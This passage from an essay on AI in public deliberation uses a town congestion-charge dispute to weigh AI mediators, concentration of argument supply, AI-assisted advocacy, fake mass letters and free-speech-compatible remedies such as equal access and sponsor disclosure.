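The same essay suggests a way to include far more people. A thousand residents could be split into 100 online tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting groups. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. But if one person at each table works nights, a concern shared by all 100 night workers could be left out of every table's statement.

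*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It argues that existing mediators save the organisers work but still require participants to read, write and keep coming back. Delegation would include people who have no time to take part, but no resident would have to hear the other side. A resident's representative could therefore agree to a charge that she had never been persuaded to accept.

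### Who supplies the arguments

McKenna's main worry about AI applies even if AI is no more persuasive than people. He pictures public debate as a "marketplace of arguments". Nobody can think of every good argument alone, so people depend on newspapers, universities, campaigners and friends for a fair sample of each side's arguments.

According to McKenna, AI threatens that supply because it can produce huge numbers of arguments in minutes and only a few companies can afford to build the most capable systems. Those companies could therefore determine which arguments most people see. This would be a problem even if the companies had good intentions, because they might be wrong about which arguments are sound.

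Suppose the town's newspaper receives 40 letters about the charge, half on each side. One company's AI then adds 360 more, 80 per cent of them in favour. Now 308 of the 400 letters, or 77 per cent, favour the charge. A casual reader could conclude that most of the good arguments are on that side, even if none of the AI's letters is more persuasive than a human's.

Concentration also makes mistakes harder to correct. Fifty human canvassers make different errors, and some will contradict others. If most residents ask the same assistant about the charge, one change to that assistant alters all their conversations at once. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *AI Epistemic Risks* that feedback loops between people and AI can narrow the range of ideas that both draw on.

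McKenna wrote when most studies found AI about as persuasive as people, and he doubted that it would ever be much better. The later experiments count against that doubt but strengthen his conclusion, since a dominant supplier is a bigger threat if its arguments also persuade better. His claim about the cost of entry is weaker, because a campaign can already run a small, free model that persuades about as well as a leading one did in 2024. But small groups lack the access to people that companies have through the assistants residents already use.

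### Cheap advocates for weak groups

The same technology could help more people argue their case. Night-shift workers have a strong case against a charge with no exemptions, but they have no transport consultant and little free time. For almost nothing, an AI could help them read the council's forecasts, find the weak assumptions and write a response. This is close to what Knight and Johnson asked for, since it gives people the means to make an effective case without guaranteeing that they win.

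If the group lacked the skill or time to write, AI removes most of the obstacle. But if nobody was listening to the group, better prose won't change that, particularly once every other group has the same tool and the council receives ten times as many submissions.

AI that makes advocacy easier also makes public support easier to fake. Feofanov uses the term "synthetic public" for the appearance of mass opinion that bots and AI-written posts create. One developer could send 500 letters in the names of invented residents. If councillors respond by ignoring letters, they will also ignore those from the night-shift workers. The council could protect these workers by checking that each letter comes from a real resident, while letting residents use whatever help they like to write it.

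### Remedies and freedom of speech

Any rule about AI persuasion has to respect the campaigners' right to speak, though the AI they use has no such right. It also has to respect the resident's interest in hearing arguments, including one-sided ones. John Stuart Mill, whom McKenna quotes, wrote, "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that."

McKenna adds that if a rule lets AI persuade people only of truths, or only with good intentions, someone has to decide whether the AI has followed it. He imagines health officials who use AI to promote a new vaccine. People who doubt the vaccine will also doubt the ruling that the AI was truthful, so people will argue about the rule as well as the vaccine. Remedies are more likely to last if each campaign can check whether the other has complied without the two first agreeing on who is right about the charge.

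**Equal access** adds speech and restricts none, so it conflicts least with either interest. The town could give both campaigns the same AI and the same number of conversations. It could also offer free help to groups outside the official campaigns, because the night-shift workers may support neither campaign. Free tools are feasible. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* (Villaplana and Malý, 2026) presents an open-source tool that organises public information about candidates. But the town can't stop a rich campaign from buying something better. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court rejected the idea of restricting some people's speech to make others relatively louder. European judges have been more willing to allow such restrictions. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld, by nine votes to eight, a British ban on paid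 political advertising on television and radio.

**Allowing AI only as a mediator** would prevent the mismatch between persuader and listener, but it would have serious drawbacks. It would stop the night-shift workers' AI from making their case, along with the Yes campaign's, and residents would lose arguments they might have wanted to hear. It would also concentrate influence in whoever ran the mediator. The idea is much more attractive as a restriction on the town's own AI. A council that puts a question to its voters shouldn't use public money to persuade any of them in private, and limiting its AI to mediation doesn't restrict anyone else.

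**Disclosure of sponsors** restricts little and gives the resident useful information. Vargiu and Nai expect future campaign rules to require disclosure when a voter is talking to an AI, and to require openness about what developers trained the model to do. The second requirement matters more, since labels barely reduced persuasion in experiments. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky asked in Scientific American how to detect a model built around an antidemocratic ideology, and openness about training would help with that too. Disclosure can threaten speech when it exposes individuals. In 1995 the US Supreme Court protected a woman who had handed out anonymous leaflets against a local school tax. A town could therefore require sponsors' names only from organisations that pay for AI conversations on a large scale, and exempt a resident who uses a chatbot to write a leaflet.

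**Limits on unsolicited persuasion** would stop an AI from starting political conversations with people who haven't asked for them. The resident could still hear any argument she wanted by opening the chat herself. US law offers some support, since the Supreme Court held in 1970 that nobody has a right to press even good ideas on an unwilling recipient. But that case concerned householders who had asked a sender to stop, and letting people opt out is a weaker rule than banning first contact.

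A ban on first contact would favour groups people have already heard of. The resident might look up the Yes campaign, but she wouldn't look for a night-shift workers' group she didn't know existed. The town could instead allow each group one short message saying who was writing and what about, and let the AI argue only if she replied.
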